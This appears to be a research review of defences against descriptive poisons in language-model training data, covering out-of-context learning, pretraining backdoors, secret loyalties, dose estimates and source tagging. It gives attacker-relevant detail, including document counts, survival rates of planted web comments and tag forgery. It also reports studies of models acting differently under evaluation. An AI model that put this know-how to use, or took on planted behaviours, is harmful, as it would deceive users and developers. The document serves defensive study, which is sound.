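# Defenses against descriptive AI poisons that leave the poisoned documents in the training data

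## How a description of an AI becomes the AI's behavior, and what it means to leave the poison in

A descriptive poison is a document that states or narrates how an AI model behaves, planted in a language model's training data so that the model comes to behave that way. Much of that data is copied from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker needs no access to the developer's computers. Developers can search the data for planted documents and delete them, or they can assume that some will always get past the search, leave them in, and arrange training so that they do little harm. The three main ways to limit the harm are to label text by its source, to add many accurate descriptions of the assistant the developers want, and to rely on later stages of training to override what the model picked up earlier.

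### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole training process of its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient guide to the order and size of the stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any document, from a news report to a half-finished chess game, but has no settled character. Midtraining continues on a smaller, better mix of data. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, weighted toward code, mathematics and question answering. The team also included some instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. A further short stage trains the model on long documents.

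Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate good answers to users' requests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and shifts the model toward the better answer in each. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, many with answers a program can check, and training reinforces the responses that scored well. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

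An outsider's best chance to poison a model is during pretraining, because developers usually curate post-training data privately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, therefore assume an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining text. They trained models from scratch on poisoned text to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The base models hardly showed the backdoor because they had not yet learned the chat format. It emerged after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught them that format. A developer who tests only the base model could therefore wrongly conclude that a poison had failed.

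### Acting on what the prompt does not contain

Suppose a company is about to train an assistant named Heron. Beforehand, a number of web pages mention in passing that Heron gives distances in nautical miles. A sailing blog praises the habit, a forum user grumbles about it, and a page of software notes lists it among the defaults. None of them shows Heron answering a question. Later a user asks the finished Heron how far Lisbon is from Porto, and the answer comes in nautical miles. Nothing in the user's question mentions the unit, and neither do the company's own instructions. The model has acted on a statement in its training data, which is what researchers call out-of-context learning or out-of-context reasoning. (In-context learning is the familiar case, where the instruction or the examples stand in the prompt.)

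Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) established the effect in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers in German, and then asked the model to respond as each chatbot. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots answering prompts. With 300 identical copies of each description, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the team attributed to noise. With 300 different paraphrases, it reached 17%. Larger models did better. Even the smallest could recite the descriptions when asked, so the difficulty was in acting on them. When the prompt identified a chatbot only by its maker, so that the model had to combine information from two documents, the best score was 9%.

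The 17% score is low, and it comes from GPT-3, a 2020 model, fine-tuned on a small artificial dataset. The role of paraphrase deserves more attention than the score because developers routinely remove duplicates from their training text. That would remove the identical copies, which had no effect, but leave the paraphrases, which worked.

A description that doesn't change a model's behavior by itself can still make the model more likely to adopt the described behavior during later training. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for cheerful film reviews and gave it a reward about ten times as large for replying in German, a bonus that the prompt did not mention. Models that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, while models without those descriptions never found the bonus. Similarly, Imran, Lamb and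 Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found that GPT-4o took on a chatbot's characteristic behavior more readily under later training if it had first trained on descriptions of that chatbot. The later training in both studies favored the described behavior. Ordinary post-training would do so only by accident, but that possibility is a risk for anyone who relies on post-training to remove a description's effects.

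Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each post-training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and a sentence in a web page can also be evidence about it. In support, they cite an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional annotations in Python code) only while someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, but it does explain how text that never addresses the model can change its behavior. It also suggests a defense, since accurate descriptions should count as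 evidence too.

### What the poison says, and when it applies

A demonstration poison shows the unwanted behavior itself, usually as a chat transcript, while a descriptive poison talks about it. Either kind can be general, meant to shift the model's conduct or preferences everywhere, or conditional, tying the behavior to some circumstance called the trigger. Heron can illustrate all the combinations.

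| | Descriptive | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| General | A forum post remarks that Heron always uses nautical miles. | A chat log has Heron answering a question about a road trip in nautical miles. |
| Conditional | A manual notes that Heron switches to nautical miles when the user mentions a boat. | In a set of chat logs, Heron uses kilometers until a user mentions a boat. |

Hu and colleagues compared poisons that describe a behavior, which they call declaration-based, with poisons that demonstrate it. With poison at 0.1% of training tokens, declarations worked at least as well as demonstrations for every model size and trigger they tried, even though demonstrations resemble what the model will later have to produce. In their largest model, of 4 billion parameters, a descriptive poison with an ordinary-looking trigger succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts after all of post-training, compared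 with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. They counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. They reason that post-training on clean data teaches a model how to use its tools without correcting a false belief about when to use them. A descriptive poison also needs no chat formatting, so filters can't rely on that formatting to find it.

Descriptions and demonstrations of a behavior are not always easy to tell apart. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) covers a general poison that favors one of two competing entities, in three formats: a chat transcript, questions and answers, and plain text with every marker of dialogue removed. In plain text, a sample favoring one entity looks like an opinion somebody posted. An assistant can also learn a behavior from stories about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports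 fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, in 100 of which a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. In a milder example, helpful characters abruptly start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, and the assistant picks up the habit. Fine-tuning on stories alone exposes a model to them far more heavily than pretraining on trillions of tokens that include a few poisoned documents, so these rates are weak evidence of what a web attacker could achieve.

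For a defender, general and conditional poisons differ mostly in how easy they are to notice. Someone who asks Heron for a few distances will notice a general habit, but a conditional one stays hidden until somebody mentions a boat. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and they matched unpoisoned models on tests of ability. A general poison is also hard to detect when it instills a goal instead of a habit, because there is no single behavior to test for. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts the usual backdoor, where the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behavior, with a model that has a general aim of advancing somebody's interests and works out what that requires.

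### Turner's worry

Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, did much to popularize the idea that descriptions of AI might already be doing this with no attacker involved. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he argued that a model pretrained to predict blog posts about how powerful AIs will probably have bad goals becomes more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted researchers to build a dataset for measuring the effect in existing models, then compare remedies at small scale before asking a laboratory to apply them at large scale. He added that people should intervene on AI training and not on human conversation, partly because self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of other tokens.

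One commenter, Raemon, doubted that the effect would matter for very capable systems, which he expected to arrive at the same bad strategies unaided. Turner replied that the model may well know that deception exists, but training it on the statement that AIs deceive might make it more inclined to deceive. Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, looked at the evidence behind one of the essay's examples, a model's stated wish to remain functional. An analysis of which training texts had influenced that answer ranked a script with the murderous computer HAL 9000 first and a passage about a man facing a snake second, so a model can learn about self-preservation without any fiction about AI. The AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, also rejects the idea that people should stop writing about such scenarios. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction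 could be a problem* reports that Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical". Since then, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a controlled pretraining study of AI discourse, has found an effect.

Most of these objections are weaker against a deliberate attacker. Raemon's point was that a capable model would reach bad strategies on its own, but no model would adopt nautical miles or loyalty to one particular company on its own. Text that causes the problem by accident is also spread thinly over the web, mixed with much contrary writing, and doesn't change in response to what developers do. An attacker can concentrate on one claim that nobody else discusses and change the text when a defense appears.

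### Why leave such text in

A planted description of Heron looks much like an honest one. Reviews, bug reports, research papers, news stories and novels all describe how AI systems behave, and a developer has good reasons to want them in the training data. Raemon, for example, hoped to use AI systems to help align more powerful ones, and he did not see how they could do that without knowing how alignment fails. *Alignment Pretraining*, an overview page on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with the study by Tice and colleagues, argues that it is hard to filter thoroughly without hurting a model's abilities, whereas supplementing the data only takes writing enough good text.

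Filtering would also have to be nearly perfect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues needed as few as 250 documents to install a backdoor. If descriptive poisons were as potent, a filter that caught 99% of a campaign of 25,000 documents would still miss 250, which would be enough. Given the results on stories about people, the filter would have to cover more than text about AI.

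### Where each defense acts

Source labeling changes how text is presented during pretraining. The developer puts a short label, or tag, in front of each document giving its source or how far to trust it, and the model learns to predict text given the tag. When the finished model answers users, the developer sets the trusted tag. If this works, the model treats the remark about nautical miles as something that anonymous pages claim, and Heron keeps using kilometers. The danger is leakage, where what the model learned under one tag shows up under another. Berglund and colleagues got an early, partial result by putting the name of an invented news outlet before each description. GPT-3 learned to repeat the version from whichever outlet had proved more reliable elsewhere in the data, but their first attempts to get a model to act on that version were inconclusive.

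To add accurate descriptions, the developer writes or generates many documents about the assistant it intends to build and includes them in pretraining or midtraining, so that the poisoned documents make up a smaller share of the descriptions the model trains on. Marks and colleagues favor this for reasons unrelated to attackers. The AIs of fiction are often poor role models, and some traits a developer may want, such as ease with being switched off, are rare in fiction. In *Story Imprinting*, the assistant adopted traits more often from characters who resembled it, and more often from helpful characters than dismissive ones, so documents about an admirable character quite unlike the assistant may help less. The added documents also need to cover the behavior the poison targets, since a thousand pages on Heron's honesty may include nothing about which units of distance it uses.

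Developers can rely on post-training to correct the poison's effects after pretraining. Every developer of an assistant does post-training anyway, so this defense seems to add no work, and it acts on the model's actual answers in the format that users will see. However, it can only correct behavior that comes up during post-training. If none of the post-training conversations mentions a boat, Heron won't be penalized for what it does when somebody mentions one.

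### Tolerating and detecting

These defenses are grouped together because they do not require anyone to decide whether a given document is a poison. Labeling meets that condition only if the tag is assigned without judging the document. A tag based on provenance, meaning the document's source site, license or crawl date, qualifies. The sailing blog gets the tag for sailing blogs whether or not its remark about Heron is true. If a content classifier assigns the tag after examining the text for, say, unflattering claims about AI, the defense depends on detection and will miss what a filter of the same quality would miss. Its one advantage over the filter is that a false alarm does less harm, because the document stays in the training data with the wrong label instead of being removed.

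Checking provenance can fail because attackers can publish on respectable sites. It also takes bookkeeping: Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that a company admit data generated partway through training only if its provenance has been tracked and vetted. Like labeling, post-training can depend on knowing about the poison. General honesty training doesn't, but training a model specifically to stop using nautical miles requires someone to have discovered that habit.

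### What would count as surviving

A defense succeeds if the model keeps its persona even when the attacker knows the defense. The attacker should know which sources get the trusted tag, what the added descriptions are about and roughly what post-training covers, and should be able to design the poison around this. Success against a poison written without this knowledge gives only an upper limit on how well the defense works.

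Because a conditional poison has no visible effect on ordinary prompts, testers have to plant the poison themselves and know its trigger. They also need an unpoisoned model for comparison, because models sometimes show the unwanted behavior anyway. In *Story Imprinting*, Kimi-K2.6 gave harmful advice to rude users at rates well above zero before any fine-tuning, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safer advice. Even a low rate per attempt can add up in use. A behavior with a 1% chance of appearing in each independent attempt has more than a 25% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts. Whether that is tolerable depends on the behavior. An occasional answer in nautical miles would do little harm, but running a command that gives away control of the user's computer could do serious harm even if it happened only once.

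## Deciding how large and how targeted an attack to plan for

Before building a defense, a developer has to decide what attack it should withstand. The attacker might want a general shift in Heron's conduct or a rule tied to some trigger. A more ambitious attacker might want Heron to secretly work for a particular yacht builder, helping it whenever a chance comes up. Researchers call this a secret loyalty and the party it serves the principal. The developer also has to assume a dose (how many poisoned documents reach the training data), a stage of training at which they arrive, and how much the attacker knows about the defense.

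### Counting documents

Researchers used to measure the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. That made large models look fairly safe, since poisoning 0.1% of a trillion tokens would mean planting a billion tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave each size about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recommendation. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model also produced gibberish after the trigger phrase.

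The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The team then took a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poison's share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned documents. The same held in fine-tuning, where raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

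For a descriptive poison, 250 documents is a sensible minimum to plan for, and the real requirement could be a good deal higher. The pretraining experiments behind that figure used simple backdoors, chosen because they show up in a base model without further training. The team did not put these models through realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behavior takes more documents. Their poison also demonstrated the behavior instead of describing it. Their largest corpus held 260 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3's pretraining.

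One fine-tuning study suggests that more complex attacks do need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model issue a hidden tool call (a request to run an outside program). No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. Adding more clean data did not protect the model. The agent study by Hu and colleagues is partial evidence against a higher requirement, since their largest model still ran the attacker's command on some prompts when poison made up 0.0005% of its pretraining tokens. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents.

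### From a web comment to the training data

An attacker doesn't control what a developer's crawler collects or what the developer's filters keep. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would end up in training data. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the edited pages through the tools that prepared Olmo 3's web data. They posted nothing on live sites.

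Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 0.15%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) for 250 documents to survive.

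Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who first finds suitable pages needs only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, successful posts. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 accepted posts from people without an account. An attacker limited to such pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough.

These numbers depend on one filtering pipeline and on Common Crawl resembling what a commercial developer collects. Some sites may also block automated posting in ways that their stored pages don't show. A more basic problem is that the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, roughly 50 tokens, while Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments supply only about 3% of the amount that worked for Souly. Training on such text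 did shift the preferences of the models Graf's team tested, but fine-tuning removed most of the shift in the larger ones.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and a repeated instruction in 1.0%. In documents meant to make a model obey harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time, but the trigger, a meaningless string, survived only 6.7% of the time. Claims that one company or product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

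A descriptive poison is much more like the last kind, because it is a claim in ordinary prose. Rewriting would destroy nearly all of the gibberish behind the 250-document figure, but it would raise the number of pages needed to plant a descriptive claim only from about 190,000 to about 285,000. Rewriting would probably remove a conditional descriptive poison's trigger if the trigger were a strange string, but a faithful rewrite would keep the trigger if it were the word "boat".

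### When the defender knows the attack

Developers can't count on a well-informed filter to make the dose irrelevant. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender nearly every advantage, and filtering still failed. They instructed a model to favor a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They then removed every answer that referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models came to name the target when asked for their favorite religion or country, which models trained on clean answers almost never did.

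The team tested 11 defenses that work on the data, some ordinary and some in which the defender knew the target and the method. When the team removed a random tenth of the data as a comparison, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favorite in 64% of answers. The figure was 66% when a judge model with a full description of the attack removed everything it found suspicious, and 44% when another model paraphrased every answer. The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of any poisoned dataset, although similar filters caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor attack. The most effective defense, a classifier trained on samples of the poison itself, stopped the attack for one of four targets.

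The experiments used fine-tuning data, and in the main ones all of it was poisoned. Someone planting web pages doesn't control the fine-tuning data and controls a far smaller share of the pretraining data. The poison also didn't describe an AI, so the result doesn't show that a judge would miss a page about Heron's habits. It does show that defenders who know exactly what an attacker is doing may still fail to find the poisoned documents, so they have good reason to plan for some getting through.

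### Whether a hidden loyalty takes a larger dose

A loyal Heron would have to know who the yacht builder is and what would help it, notice openings that the poison never mentioned, judge the risk of getting caught, and choose an action. It would also need a lasting inclination to do all this, which the attacker can instill only through training data. This would probably take many more documents than training a fixed response to a cue. Those documents would also give a filter more to detect, because they have to include information about the yacht builder.

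The reply is that a capable model already has most of what it needs to act as a covert agent. If a prompt told it that it secretly worked for a well-known government, it could work out, without further training, what that government wants and how a covert agent behaves. Its pretraining text is full of advertisers, propagandists and disloyal employees. On this view, the poison only has to attach a familiar type of character to Heron, and small datasets can do that. Draganov and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on facts about Hitler gave a model his persona. Making a model serve an obscure yacht builder would take the attacker more work than making it serve a government, since the model knows less about the yacht builder's interests.

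This reply is convincing about what the model knows but less so about what it is inclined to do. A prompt gives the model instructions, whereas a web page only describes Heron as behaving in a certain way. Imitating a known character is also much easier than pursuing someone's interests in situations that nobody described.

The closest thing to a measurement is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), which fine-tuned models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would favor one politician, but only when the user already leaned that way. After about 60,000 training conversations, all three models did so in about 70% of suitable test conversations and almost never for other politicians. The same method needed 896 examples to install a fixed trigger and response in the middle-sized model with 100% success.

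That is a gap of more than sixtyfold, which Lamerton and Roger attribute to the complexity of the behavior, but some of it may have other causes. Part of the 60,000 conversations taught the model when to refuse, and encouraging violence, unlike reciting a fixed, harmless sentence, goes against the model's earlier safety training. The gap may also understate how much data a broader loyalty would need, because the loyalty they achieved was limited to one principal and one kind of circumstance, and it appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those used in training. The models in *Phantom Transfer* only named a favorite, which is even further from scheming on its behalf. Both studies used fine-tuning, so neither shows what planted web pages could do. They justify planning for a larger dose when the aim is a loyalty, but not assuming that an attacker can't supply it.

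### Placement and the attacker's knowledge

Someone who publishes on the web usually can't choose when in training a document will appear, so random placement is the natural assumption for pretraining. Poison that arrives late is worse for the defender. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A document that first appears in midtraining has less clean text after it to weaken its effect, and it is less diluted because midtraining uses far less text than pretraining. A thorough test would therefore include a run with all the poison in midtraining.

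An attacker who could reach both pretraining and post-training data might use both. Web pages could make the idea of a loyal Heron familiar to the model, and a few innocent-looking examples in post-training could bring out the behavior. A developer who assumes that the post-training data is clean is ruling out this attack and ought to say so. A poison in Heron's base model may also affect the developer's safety monitor if the monitor is fine-tuned from the same base model.

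Attackers can learn a lot about some defenses because developers of open models publish their data sources and filtering code. Graf and colleagues tested whether this helps an attacker who plants comments. They had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, and the share that passed did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, most of which the commenter didn't write. Knowing how a defense works should help more against source labels and added descriptions, where the attacker can choose a site and a claim that suit the defense.

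### Setting the dose of a test

Developers can't afford to retrain a frontier model for every defense they consider, so they test on smaller models and less data. They must choose whether to match the number of poisoned documents they expect or the share of the data they expect to be poisoned. Souly's results and *SilentCall* suggest that the number matters more. In *Phantom Transfer* the share mattered, and 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Matching the number is safer because the same number of documents makes up a larger share of a smaller dataset. The test is then at least as hard as the real attack whether the number or the share matters, though larger models may still be more vulnerable, as in the agent study by Hu and colleagues.

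That reasoning assumes clean data never helps the attacker, but in fine-tuning it sometimes does. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the same user name. The trained model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name was present and never when it was absent. In the poisoned lists the name and the task always occur together, so training can link German to either. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, so training links German to the name instead.

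The attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison. In a similar experiment, a model trained on 600 poisoned examples and a large amount of clean data adopted a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of answers when the trigger was present. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, it did so in 7.7%. Unrelated clean text weakened the effect, so the clean text in a test should resemble the poison. For Heron, the test should include many pages that discuss its units of distance and don't mention boats. Clarke's team did not test pretraining, where poisoned examples would make up a far smaller share of the data.

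Reasonable doses to test would be 250, 1,000 and several thousand documents for a simple general or conditional poison, and tens of thousands for a loyalty. Many studies instead poison 0.1% of tokens, which is convenient in a small experiment but very large at full scale. In Olmo 3's pretraining, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of the length Souly used. A defense that fails at that rate might still work against anything an outsider could plant.

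## Labeling documents by source during pretraining

A source tag preserves the record of where a document came from, which web pages usually lose before they reach a model. Without the tag, a sailing forum's remark about Heron and Heron's official manual both arrive as plain text, and the model can tell them apart only by their wording.

### The procedure

The work has five steps:

1. Choose a tag for each document from facts that are available without reading it, such as the site it came from. Common Crawl stores the address of every page, so this costs very little.
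2. Put the tag in front of the text in a fixed format.
3. Train the model to predict the tokens of the document but not those of the tag.
4. Leave the tag off some documents, so that the model also works without one.
5. Put the trusted tag in front of every conversation, both in post-training and when people use the finished assistant.

Ordinary pretraining maximizes log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a document x. Conditional training maximizes log p(x | c), the log-probability of the document given its tag c. A language model predicts one token at a time, so this is the sum of log p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the document. The tag is part of the input, but loss masking excludes its tokens from the loss, the error that training reduces.

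Suppose the sailing forum's page states that Heron gives distances in nautical miles. Training raises the probability of that statement after the forum's tag. The model can learn either that the forum makes the claim or that the claim is true, and both reduce the loss on this page equally. This loss doesn't constrain what the model predicts after any other tag. Source labeling therefore lets a model associate a claim only with its source, but doesn't force it to.

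### What a prompt without a tag draws on

If the developer leaves the tag off, the model in effect averages over sources. The probability of a text is p(x) = Σ p(c) p(x | c), where the sum runs over all tags and p(c) is the share of documents with tag c. A user's question q changes the weights, because some sources are more likely than others to contain such a question. The probability of an answer a is then Σ p(c | q) p(a | q, c), where p(c | q) is the probability of each source given the question and p(a | q, c) is the probability of the answer given that source and the question.

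An untagged prompt still makes some sources seem more likely than others. A question about Heron and boats resembles a sailing forum post, so it gives the forum's claims more weight than a question about a road trip would. The trigger of a conditional poison can therefore both satisfy the stated condition and make the poisoned source seem more likely.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, used this decomposition to explain an experiment with artificial languages. They trained small models on sentences generated from 32 grammars. In the fully tagged runs, half the sentences carried a tag identifying the grammar and half carried none. They gave each model the start of a sentence, without a tag, and had it write the rest. Given the first five tokens, a model trained without tags completed the sentence grammatically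 81% of the time, while the fully tagged model never did. Given the first 25 tokens, the two performed about equally, at 82% and 83%.

The tags identified the grammar, so the model had less need to infer it from the sentence. A simple classifier given the tagged model's internal state after five tokens identified the grammar no better than chance. Real web text has many more clues to its origin than these sentences, so the size of the effect won't carry over. But users' questions are often short, and a developer who trains with tags and deploys without them can't be sure which source the model will follow when answering them.

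### MeCo

The most detailed account of source tagging on real web text is *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to help models learn more from the same data. It does not cover poisoning. In its method, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), each document in the first 90% of training begins with a line containing "URL:" and the domain name of its site, followed by a blank line. The last 10%, the cooldown, uses untagged documents that the model has not seen before, and training otherwise continues unchanged.

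Gao and colleagues trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens this way and tested it without tags. It averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, hence the paper's figure of 33% less data. The method also improved results at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and with two other collections of web text. The researchers ran each setting only once, although three different endings to the same ordinary run gave averages that varied by only about 0.1.

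Without the cooldown, a model trained entirely on tagged text averaged only 50.3 when tested without tags, and its score on one test of common sense fell from 64.8 to 37.2. Every document it had seen began with a tag, so an untagged question was unlike anything in its training. Mixing the untagged 10% evenly through training also avoided most of the drop, with an average of 56.4. Cooldowns of 20% and 30% of training gave averages of 56.8 and 56.2.

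The success of the cooldown also suggests a risk for defenders. The model learned from tagged documents for 90% of its training, yet it answered untagged questions better than an ordinary model did, so much of what it learned under the tags must have been available without them. Gao and colleagues wanted this, but a planted claim could become available in the same way.

The tags also kept their influence after the cooldown. On the common-sense test without worked examples, the model scored 60.9% with a trivia site's tag in front of each question, 53.6% with the tag of an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no tag. Invented addresses, such as one for a made-up quiz site, raised the average over all ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2. Putting Wikipedia's tag first made the model's freely generated text much less toxic. It also reduced toxicity somewhat in the ordinary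 model, which had never trained with tags, so part of this effect comes from what a Wikipedia address normally suggests about the text after it.

In another run, Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, always using the same string for the same site. The average was again 56.7, so the model benefited from knowing which documents came from the same site and didn't need the names themselves. This is useful for a defender because a readable tag is easy to forge. An attacker who knows the format can write a trusted site's tag in the middle of a page, and the text after it will look in training as if it came from that site. A random code that the developer keeps secret, or a reserved token that ordinary text can never produce, prevents this.

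Gao and colleagues state that they did not study how tags interact with post-training. This is the most important gap for the defense, because post-training turns a base model into Heron. Large developers are adopting source tags anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose developers began each pretraining document with a readable line giving its content type, language, domain and source. They say they did this to make learning more efficient. They trained the model to predict this line as well as the document, then masked the line's loss once they judged that the model had learned to use it.

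### Tags that score the content

Researchers used conditional training to control what a model says before anyone tried website tags at this scale. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated every sentence, for example for its likelihood of being toxic, and the team put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it depending on whether the score passed a threshold. When they started the model with the "good" token, its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. They left the token off a random 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

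Korbak's team included the tag tokens in the loss, so their models learned to produce the tags as well as follow them. A model could write "bad" partway through an answer and continue accordingly, so the team had to block that token during generation. Masking the loss on the tag, as MeCo does, makes a model much less likely to switch sources by itself.

Tagging from the start also worked better than tagging late. In a task where the model had to avoid revealing personal information, the violation rate was 0.0013 when tags were present throughout training and 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half. Adversarial prompts still worked to some extent. Over ten rounds of automated attacks, the share of bad output rose for every method tested, without leveling off.

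In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labeled for safety, then scattered a warning token across 5% of the positions in each passage the classifier rated unsafe. As the model wrote its answers, they repeatedly checked how likely the warning token was to come next in each candidate continuation and discarded the half where it was most likely.

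Maini and colleagues then tested whether the tag still worked after further training. They fine-tuned their models on grade-school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The model that had seen warning tokens in pretraining then complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model that had first seen them in instruction tuning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tag's timing, because the first model's pretraining data also included rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. Those additions alone had cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. The team also included a small number of tagged answers in instruction tuning to preserve the token's meaning, and a developer using source tags should probably do the same.

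Neither approach would do much against a descriptive poison. Both depend on a classifier that recognizes bad text, and a remark that Heron uses nautical miles is neither toxic nor unsafe. Training the classifier to spot such remarks would make the defense depend on detecting the poison again. The studies are still relevant because they show that tags can change a model's output a great deal and that early tagging works better. Tags can also apply to single sentences, which Korbak's team found worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

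### How fine the tag should be, and where it goes

A defender would prefer coarse tags, perhaps only "trusted" and "untrusted". Research on training efficiency suggests that coarse tags bring little of the benefit that URLs do. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with various tags, then tested them without tags on nine standard benchmarks.

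| Tag before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site's domain name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score with two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, unlimited wording | 47.3 |

The three-level quality score is the closest of these to a trust level. It neither helped nor noticeably hurt, which is acceptable for a defense, since the purpose is not faster learning. Coarse tags can still steer a model. An earlier study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), put the highest quality score in front of the test questions, which raised the average test result of the model trained with those scores from 46.6 to 47.0. With topic and format tags that matched the questions, the corresponding model went from 46.7 to 47.5. These tests measure general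 knowledge, and the same tags could have a much larger or smaller effect on a claim about Heron.

Combining tags is riskier. When the earlier study combined web addresses with quality scores, the average fell to 46.1, below that of ordinary training. In the later study, a model trained with both addresses and the two-digit score gradually lost its early advantage, until it did about as well as one without tags. It seems better to derive one trust tag from the address than to put a trust tag beside it.

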